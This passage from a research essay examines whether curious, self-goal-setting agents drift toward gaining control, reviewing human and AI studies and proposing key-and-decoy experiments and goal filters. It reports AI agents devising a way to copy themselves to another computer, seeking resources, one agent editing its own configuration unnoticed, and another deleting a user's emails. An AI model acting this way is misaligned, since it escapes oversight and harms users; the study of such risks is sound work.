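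Total empowerment is also a poor measure of a player's current position. If a player dies, the next episode starts with an empty inventory, but the total doesn't fall, because it includes every situation the player has ever experienced. It measures how much the player has learned about influencing the world. A control goal, by contrast, has to leave the player in a better position than before.

The participants chose their own goals, and some announced them aloud. Children said things like "I need to mine some stuff" and "I wanna get the tree". The researchers used a language model to identify remarks that expressed goals, which made up 21% of children's remarks to themselves and 10% of adults'. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who expressed goals more often also unlocked more achievements per episode. The correlation was strong (0.8), but the group was very small.

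These remarks are the closest thing in the study to a record of sampled goals, but the researchers didn't sort the goals by whether achieving them would increase the player's influence. They also had no baseline for how often such goals would come up. We therefore can't tell from the study whether people favoured control goals, or which signal guided their choices.

### Making a human or an alien

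One way to separate influence from progress is to compare discoveries that count as equal progress but open up different numbers of options. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) does this with the online game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, which they keep. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (about 1.3%) work.

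Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help to create, rather than as a channel capacity in bits. Combining life with either clay or space adds one element to the player's collection. Clay makes a human, which can lead to 83 other elements, whereas space makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO.

The researchers analysed about 4.7 million attempted combinations by 29,493 players. People were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had higher empowerment. The slope of this relationship was 0.47 for people and 0.04 for simulated players who chose at random, and the latter was not significantly different from zero.

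Empowerment also helped predict whether people would keep playing. They were more likely to continue if they had recently made empowering elements, but less likely if their recent attempts had succeeded. This makes it unlikely that success alone kept people playing. Brändle and colleagues suggest that players may like to stop after a success.

Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to comparing the choice of control goals with a baseline. People chose what to make, and they used empowering elements more readily than they would have by choosing at random. But drift, by definition, requires this preference to grow as people play, and the comparison with random play does not test whether it did.

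It's also unclear which signal guided the players. In this game, an element's empowerment is the number of discoveries it makes possible, so a player who planned ahead and cared only about discovering new elements would also prefer a human to an alien. The robot that planned for future learning progress valued its key for the same reason. To tell the two motives apart, researchers would need an element that gave players more control without leading to anything new.

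The preference for empowering elements disappeared in a version of the game whose elements had no recognisable meanings. People apparently relied on their knowledge of the world to guess that a human would have more uses than an alien. A robot that starts training without such knowledge must learn what keys open before it can prefer them for that reason. An agent built on a language model might have the preference from the start, because the model was trained on text about keys.

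Children may explore differently from adults. Earlier studies found that they are more likely to seek out uncertainty, and *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* builds on those findings by comparing the two groups in a game of this kind.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) applies the contrast between empowerment and uncertainty to language models playing *Little Alchemy 2*. A neural network first predicts each element's empowerment. This value then rises when the element helps to create something new and falls slightly when a combination fails. The value therefore partly reflects past success, so a language model that reused whatever had worked before could appear to seek empowerment.

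### Three star machines

Being able to produce many outcomes is different from being able to choose between them. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) separated the two in an experiment with 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults. Participants watched a narrator put stars into the slots of three machines on a screen, and each machine produced a star that could differ in size from the original.

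The steerable machine's large, medium and small slots each made a star of the matching size. The constant machine made stars of one size whichever slot the narrator used. The random machine made all three sizes, but the slot had no effect on which one came out. If the slot is the action and the size is the outcome, the steerable machine gives its user log2 3, or about 1.6 bits, of empowerment, and the other two give none.

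Participants then had to make particular objects by choosing a machine and a slot. When the researchers added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star, 81% of adults and 46% of children chose that slot on the steerable machine. Yiu and colleagues put the chance level at one in three. Participants also applied what they had learned to hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness.

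The researchers assigned these tasks, so success shows what participants understood more than what they preferred. Participants came closest to a free choice at the end, when the researchers asked which machine they would keep to "work to make new things", and which they would keep if they could have more things to play with.

| Machine kept | Children, for work | Adults, for work | Children, for play | Adults, for play |
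|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable | 49% | 75% | 31% | 59% |
| Constant | 31% | 18% | 34% | 21% |
| Random | 20% | 7% | 35% | 20% |

Some of these percentages follow from the paper's test statistics. The paper gives 66.7% as the share of adults who kept the random machine for work, but this must be a misprint for 6.67%, since 75% kept the steerable one.

Keeping the steerable machine is the only choice that gives the participant any control over the outcome, so it counts as the control goal here. The baseline for this choice is one in three. For work, adults exceeded the baseline by 42 percentage points and children by 15. For play, adults exceeded it by 26 points, while children fell 2 points short, well within the range of chance.

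The question about work partly determines its own answer, because anyone who has to make new things on request needs a machine that does what they want. Play is closer to setting one's own goals, and when choosing a machine for play, the children showed no preference for control. Some of them may not have known which machine was steerable, and guessing would push their choices towards one in three. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same children favoured the steerable machine for work. Yiu and colleagues suggest that the children's greater use of the random machine may reflect either noisy answers or a particular sensitivity to information gain.

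Adults preferred the steerable machine when playing, which is fairly good evidence that they value control even without an assigned task. It doesn't show whether they valued control for its own sake or for what they imagined making with it. Each participant also chose only once for each purpose, so the experiment can't show whether the preference grows with practice.

In a second experiment, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. One let them control the size of a star while its brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. Each machine offered three controllable outcomes, so neither gave more influence overall, and people were choosing the kind of control that suited the task.

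Yiu and colleagues also describe older experiments with infants, who can't have been following instructions. In one, babies as young as three months learned to kick to move a crib mobile tied to one foot by a ribbon. In such experiments, infants kept making the movements even when they had almost stopped looking at the result and only glanced to check that it had worked. In another study, infants smiled and cooed when their own actions caused an effect, but not when the same effect happened independently of them.

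This suggests that causing things to happen is rewarding very early in life. But the babies were using control they already had, and the experiments didn't test whether they would work to reach a position that gave them more. A goal sampler based on learning progress would also practise kicking while it was getting better at it.

### Language models with nothing to do

Agents built on language models often state their goals in words, so their choices are easier to record than a baby's. But they need instructions even when they have no task, and those instructions can produce some of the behaviour researchers hope to observe.

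Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models of the time, three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's output in one cycle became a note to itself for the next. The agent could store and search its own memories and message a human operator, but it couldn't act on anything else. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Pattern | Runs | Models |
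|---|---|---|
| Building projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Running experiments on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophical reflection on its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one project, o3 designed an algorithm inspired by ants and wrote a program to test it, although it couldn't run the program. A Gemini agent predicted its own next action incorrectly. The models clearly differ, but the boundaries between patterns are less clear. Szeider describes no scoring rules and no second person who classified the runs independently. He also notes that the Grok run he counted as a project, in which the agent built a simulation of emotions, had a philosophical side.

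The system prompt gave each agent no external task and left it free to do what it wanted. It also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose proactively what to explore. One o3 agent then set itself the objective of building a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", repeating the prompt's phrase. The operator also influenced some runs. The operator told the Gemini agent that its purpose was unguided exploration, and an Opus agent changed direction after the operator challenged its reasoning.

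The agents chose their own goals, but no measured signal such as learning progress guided them. Their choices came from the models' training, the prompt and the conversation so far. The software could also push an agent weakly towards novelty by warning it when its reflections became repetitive, but it rarely gave this warning in runs this short.

Szeider reports that no agent asked for more capabilities. In such a bare environment, asking the operator for new tools would have been one of the few obvious control goals. If the 18 runs were independent, zero requests would still be compatible with a true request rate of up to about 15%. They were probably not fully independent, because runs of the same model tended to be alike. There is also no baseline, because nobody can list every goal an agent could have written down.

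In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, could run code and read, write and list files. If the user gave it no task, it had to propose one and carry it out. The system prompt encouraged the agent to be curious, explore its environment and read its files, much as Cloos and colleagues described their agents as curious. The agent explored the files only when it had this encouragement, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones.

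When it chose its own tasks, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter and programs that checked for prime numbers, palindromes and leap years. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these tasks are common in the model's training data. Unlike the proposer in Absolute Zero, this model had probably never been trained to propose tasks, so its training data best explains its choices.

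The programs the agent saved can count as tools, but most would have added little to its influence because it could already run its own code. The agent also sometimes forgot to record that it had finished a task and then proposed it again. Anyone counting its goals could mistake these repeats for a preference. Nachkov and colleagues describe what happened without counting the goals or comparing them with a baseline, so we can't tell from their study whether the agent favoured control.

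### Agents that had to pay to stay alive

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had long-term memories, tools, social media accounts and ways to receive payment. Each call to a language model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead.

The agents' underlying software came with an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition or power-seeking. In late April, the researchers removed this instruction, along with a default that kept idle agents silent. They also began telling the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, but Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate spontaneous change from the effects of the new instructions.

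Several of the agents' activities look like control goals. The agents often asked for new tools and sensors, which the researchers added. The agents also worked out a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to another computer if its host failed. One agent turned its essays into a book and sold a copy for $5. Other activities did not obviously increase an agent's influence. A second agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and a third made animations out of text characters.

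No agent earned enough to survive on its initial balance of $600, so the researchers provided a basic income of $15 a day from 9 May. The book brought in about $5.

Under these conditions, the agents needed money to stay alive, so even an agent with no preference for control could choose to earn it. Similarly, disabling the switch was worthwhile for the earlier robot because it risked being turned off. Masumori and colleagues sorted about 10,500 messages by whether the agent was replying or writing unprompted, but not by the kind of goal. Without a count of each kind of goal, and without otherwise identical agents that could never run out of money, we can't tell from this study whether control goals exceeded a baseline.

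The researchers saw no harmful escalation, seizure of resources or attempts to escape containment. They caution that this does not guarantee safety, because people controlled the agents' resources and could stop any agent.

The OpenLife agents often asked for new capabilities, but Szeider's never did. The two groups had different instructions, tools and models, and the OpenLife agents ran for weeks with people around who might grant their requests. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and so could the threat of running out of money.

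## How could drift be tested for and limited?

To test for drift, researchers need goals that differ only in the influence they bring. Otherwise, as in Crafter and Little-Zoo, an agent that is merely becoming more skilled will also collect more tools, which could be mistaken for drift. One solution is to give the agent two similar keys, only one of which fits a lock.

### Two keys and one lock

In this constructed design, the robot has 20 achievable goals. Four are to put a working device, such as a key or a card, in its tray, and each working device opens a different room. Another four are to fetch decoys. Each decoy is paired with a working device of the same shape and weight and hangs equally far away, but opens nothing. The other twelve goals are block arrangements. Before each run, the researchers randomly choose which device in each pair works. The two devices are then equally hard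 to fetch, and on average the robot learns to fetch them equally quickly.

None of the 20 goals lies behind a door, so the robot never needs a device to achieve another goal. After each success it gets 50 more steps, so it can discover what a device opens. The world is small enough for the researchers to calculate empowerment exactly and confirm that only the working devices raise it.

Control goals make up 4 of the 20 achievable goals, or 20%, so a sampler that picks them 35% of the time exceeds that share by 15 percentage points. The decoys help explain the excess.

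| Sampler (constructed example) | Working devices | Decoys | Block arrangements | Excess over 20% | Working devices minus decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Favours hard goals | 35% | 35% | 30% | +15 points | 0 points |
| Favours influence | 35% | 20% | 45% | +15 points | +15 points |

The last two samplers have the same excess, but only one treats a working key differently from a decoy. The gap between working devices and decoys is therefore better evidence of a preference for influence than the excess alone.

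The researchers would train robots that differ only in which of five samplers they use. If the room resets after every attempt and the scoring rules fully determine the samplers' choices, the results should be as follows.

| Sampler | Excess over 20% | Working devices minus decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress (LP) | Above zero only while success rates on working devices change faster than average | 0 on average |
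| Coverage | Below zero while the robot rarely reaches the devices, then 0 | 0 on average |
| Learnability, p(1 − p) | Above zero while working devices score higher than the average goal | 0 on average |
| Empowerment gain | +80 points once the robot knows what the devices open | +100 points |

If LP, coverage or learnability favours influence, its gap should rise above zero during training. The formulas give no reason to expect this, but other parts of a working system, such as MAGELLAN's predictor, could create a gap, which the experiment would reveal.

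The researchers would need many runs, because chance early successes can produce a large gap in either direction. If an LP sampler's robot happens to succeed with a decoy first, the sampler will have the robot practice with that decoy more. Suppose the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. With three runs, the standard error of the average gap would be about 12 points, so a 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. With thirty runs, the standard error would be under 4 points.

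A second version of the experiment would add goals behind the doors. A sampler that plans for future learning progress should favour the working devices, while one that scores only recent progress should not. If the robot favours the working devices only in this version, the reason is probably the practice they make possible.

Without resets, the researchers should record which device of each pair the robot takes first. An empowerment maximiser that knows what the devices open would take the working one first every time, and the other samplers would do so about half the time. The share of draws that go to working devices would be a poor measure, because an empowerment maximiser takes each one once and then gains nothing by taking it again. In a run of 1,000 draws, those four choices would make up only 0.4%, even though the robot had acquired everything useful.

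They could also add goals that involve destroying a device, such as dropping it down a drain. An empowerment maximiser would avoid dropping a working key but not a decoy. An absolute-LP sampler might return to "key in the tray" after the key was gone, because its success rate on that goal had fallen. It would do the same for a lost decoy, so returning to the key goal would not by itself show an attempt to regain influence.

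### What the policy adds

The policy may also fetch devices while pursuing other goals, and holding the sampler uniform shows how often it does. Suppose that under uniform sampling, the goal is to fetch a working device in 20 of every 100 attempts, and the robot always succeeds at it. If the robot takes a working device in 28 of every 100 attempts, then 8 of those come from the 80 attempts at other goals, a rate of 10%. The sampler can't have caused these extra 8, because it didn't favor device goals.

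If an LP sampler picks working devices as goals 35% of the time, and the policy still takes one in 10% of its attempts at other goals, the robot should take a working device in 35 + 0.1 × 65, or 41.5%, of all attempts. If it took one in 55% of attempts instead, the policy would be taking a working device in 20 of every 65 attempts at other goals, or about 31%, so the LP sampler's choice of goals had probably changed the policy too. To check, the researchers could stop training the policy and give it uniformly drawn goals. If the habit persisted, the robot would take a working device in about 45% of attempts.

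### Real and believed influence

A robot may also seek influence from a device that it wrongly believes will provide it. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose empowerment as a measure of agency in AI systems and distinguish two ways of calculating it. Objective empowerment uses the true effects of the agent's actions, and subjective empowerment uses the effects the agent expects. Neither quite measures what they call true empowerment, which is what the agent can actually do, and they have no working definition of it.

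If the robot's model wrongly predicts that a decoy opens a room, fetching the decoy may raise its subjective empowerment by 2 bits without changing its objective empowerment. A sampler that maximised subjective empowerment would choose the decoy, and a test based only on objective empowerment would miss this attempt to gain influence.

Researchers could detect drift toward empowerment by secretly changing which key opens a door. Suppose the robot has learned that the red key opens it, and the researchers make the blue key work instead. A sampler that maximises subjective empowerment gain would keep choosing the red key until the robot discovered the change. A learning-progress (LP) sampler would have no reason to react, because the robot's success at putting either key in the tray would stay the same.

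Wilson and colleagues demonstrate their measure in a T-shaped maze with cheese placed at random in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Entering either arm traps it there.

| Situation in the maze | Distinguishable options | Subjective empowerment, one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, because left and right offer the same odds | 1 bit |
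| Trapped in an arm | 1 | 0 bits |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | About 1.6 bits |

Some researchers argue that exploration raises empowerment, so an agent that acts to reduce its uncertainty will gain control even if empowerment is not an explicit objective. If this were true in general, curious goal samplers might well drift toward control.

The maze supports the narrower claim that visiting the cue changes what the agent knows, but not what the maze allows. Someone who already knew where the cheese was would calculate 1.6 bits for the starting position too. Exploration can also lower subjective empowerment if the agent's beliefs are wrong. A robot that expects a decoy to open a door may think it has 4 bits of empowerment, then try the lock and discover that it has 2. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand to match the maze, so this can't happen in their example. Their agent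 also has no goal sampler whose choices could change during training.

A test for drift has to use potential empowerment, as Wilson and colleagues do in the maze. Actual empowerment, as they define it, counts only the choices that an agent's preferences leave open, so it is zero for an agent that always visits the cue and then takes the cheese.

### Larger worlds and agents that use language

In a large world, researchers have to estimate empowerment. Randomly sampling actions tends to undervalue keys, so a working key and a decoy may get the same score. Including some devices with known effects would help, because researchers could then check that the estimate separates them from decoys.

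Since a key's value also depends on the horizon, researchers should choose the horizons before training and report the results for all of them. They could also compare a robot that has the key with one whose key no longer exists. In the sixteen-cell building, the two robots' empowerment differs by 2 bits at both eight and twenty steps, because the second robot can't fetch the key at any horizon.

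When an agent acts through language, its measured empowerment also depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose an agent can send an operator any of eight requests. If the agent's own messages count as observations, it has 3 bits of empowerment even if the operator ignores them all. If only the operator's response counts, and the operator always grants the same one of the eight requests and refuses the rest, the agent has 1 bit. If the operator refuses every request in the same words, the agent has 0 bits.

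Wilson and colleagues encountered a similar problem in their maze. A standard empowerment measure combines the agent's position, its reward and the cue into 24 possible observations. Each action then leads to different observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start and visiting the cue can't increase it. They suggest counting only the observations about which the agent has preferences. That would make the measure more relevant to the agent's current aims, but it could miss new influence over things the agent doesn't yet care about, and a test for drift should detect that influence.

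*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates empowerment from records of what agents wrote and what happened next. It averages the influence of an agent's actions over the situations the agent encounters, and treats the prompt, memories and written reasoning as part of what determines the agent's behaviour. The paper proposes this average as a proxy for capability. This is a drawback when testing for drift, because the average mixes the agent's skill with the position it is in and can change with the prompt. To measure how much a new password added to an agent's empowerment, researchers would have to compare the same agent with and without the password, keeping the prompt and memories the same.

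The horizon is harder to choose here too, because influence through people can take time. If an agent asks for a tool today and its operator installs it next week, a calculation with a ten-message horizon may give the request no value.

### Limiting the goals and their scores

Wilson and colleagues suggest that as an agent's empowerment increases, physical restrictions become less effective and people will have to shape its preferences instead. Their maze contains no such controls, so it doesn't test this claim. Physical restrictions can still work on an empowered agent. For example, a robot with 4 bits of empowerment can't pass through a door that none of its keys opens.

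Designers can restrict a goal sampler directly by fixing its list of goals or by filtering the goals it generates. When filtering, they need to consider what the agent must do to achieve each goal. For example, removing "door open" does little if "stand by the far window" remains and the window is in the locked room, because the agent still has to open the door to get there.

Errors also matter more if the sampler already favours control. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 goals, of which 200 are control goals, and the filter misclassifies 10% of each kind. This leaves 20 control goals and 720 others. A uniform sampler would then choose a control goal 2.7% of the time. A sampler ten times as likely to choose any given control goal as any given non-control goal would choose a control goal 22% of the time. Without the filter, it would choose one 71% of the time, so even an imperfect filter helps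 a lot.

Another option is to subtract a penalty from a goal's score in proportion to its empowerment gain. Simple versions can backfire. Suppose a sampler chooses the goal with the highest value of

LP − 0.1 × empowerment gain

| Goal (constructed example) | LP | Empowerment gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 0.10 | +2 bits | −0.10 |
| Spin a block | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Drop into the pit | 0.15 | −2 bits | 0.35 |

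The sampler avoids the key but sends the robot into the pit, because the formula rewards losing influence. If the formula penalised only gains in influence, the sampler would choose to spin a block instead.

The penalty would still depend on the horizon and on whose beliefs the calculation used. If it used the robot's beliefs, a key would carry no penalty until the robot knew what the key opened. Like any limit on the sampler, the penalty also wouldn't stop the policy from taking the key while attempting other goals.

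### Goals derived from a human purpose

Designers can also start with what people want the robot to do. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) defines a purpose as what people want a robot to learn, do or avoid in any environment. The robot turns a purpose into a desire of its own, and then into specific goals for its current environment. For example, "fruits sorted into different containers" could become "two apples in this box and two pears in that one".

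The robot has to understand the purpose correctly, balance it against others, find goals that fit it and learn to achieve them. Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined robot whose user wants it to visit people during the day. The user rewards it for doing so, but it also visits them at night because nothing discourages this. The user then adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night.

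A purpose could leave control goals unrestricted in the same way, if the user didn't think to mention keys. Baldassarre and colleagues formalise two cases. In one, the robot must be able to reliably achieve at least one goal that fulfils the purpose, and in the other it must be able to achieve all of them. A robot could meet either condition and still collect keys the rest of the time. The framework also allows a robot to generate new desires as means to existing ones, and its examples of built-in needs include acquiring energy and other resources. A purpose therefore directs a robot's goals but doesn't necessarily limit its influence.

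In simulation, a user's purpose can direct what a robot practices. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) gave a simulated robot arm a spoken purpose, such as learning to manipulate blue objects. A language model chose the relevant objects, and the arm started near one of them. The arm earned rewards for approaching and lifting these objects, in addition to the usual reward for novelty.

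The arm did better on goals involving the chosen colour than arms trained with two methods that did not use a purpose. It learned to pick up cubes and put them in boxes, which the others barely began to learn, but it lost some skill on unrelated goals. Cartoni and colleagues did only three training runs for each purpose and did not measure empowerment. Their method could just as easily increase practice with control goals, for instance if the user asked the robot to learn about keys.

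Misunderstandings are another source of failure. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, used language models to turn vague requests into robot goals, which they call missions, and drives. A drive is a formula that returns zero when the robot has achieved the mission and rises the further the robot is from achieving it. One model asked the user questions until the user confirmed that it had understood the request. Others then wrote the missions and drives.

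Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested 15 vague wordings of each of three tasks. Missions were valid significantly more often when the user had answered questions. Even with this help, the drives for stacking cylinders by size were invalid in 6 of 15 cases, usually because the description was still ambiguous. Ambiguous descriptions also tended to produce different drives on repeated runs, and the researchers suggest asking the user more questions when the drives differ.

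Their system can turn a means into a goal. When the purpose was to arrange apples by colour, one of the missions was to have the red apple in hand, and that mission had its own weight and drive. If the purpose were to tidy a locked room, a similar system might make "key in hand" a mission. The robot would then have a control goal, acquiring keys, that the user never asked for.

### Asking people to approve goals

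People could review each goal before the sampler is allowed to use it. This might be more reliable than an empowerment estimate for identifying control goals such as "copy the administrator's password". At one minute each, however, the 25,000 goals in the MAGELLAN experiment would take about 417 hours to review. If people reviewed only the 5% that an automatic check rated most suspicious, the work would fall to about 21 hours, but they would not see the control goals that the check had missed. Reviewers could also approve a harmless goal without realising that the policy would take a key to achieve it.

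In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) recommend both human review and this kind of layered checking. The paper revises one they released in 2025, so the two versions are not independent evidence. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn to predict better over time. They argue that a safety check made at one point may not cover what such a system produces later.

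They therefore want oversight and evaluation to continue while a system runs. They also suggest making agents explain their decisions in plain language, testing risky actions in simulations and setting firm rules, and they call on policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable systems. They acknowledge that people may be unable to judge complex outputs and that rules can't cover every unsafe behaviour.

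Two of their proposals would do little against drift if used alone. One keeps exploration within a set distance of past behaviour and known safety limits, and the other limits the complexity of what a system produces. But a small change in behaviour can bring a large gain in influence. For example, picking up a key is simple, and it is hardly new for a robot that has spent a month handling blocks.

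The paper's evidence is mainly formal arguments and incident reports, with no experiment on how agents choose goals. According to the formal argument, an open-ended system's future outputs become harder to predict, but this doesn't imply that those outputs will increase the system's influence. In one incident, an agent running on software called OpenClaw began to delete a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask for confirmation first. The agent was still pursuing its assigned task, so the failure was in how it carried it out.

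In a more relevant incident, an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. An agent that edits its own instructions could influence which goals it sets later. But Sheth and colleagues don't report what else the agent could have chosen or how often it made such choices, so we can't tell from the incident whether it favoured control goals.
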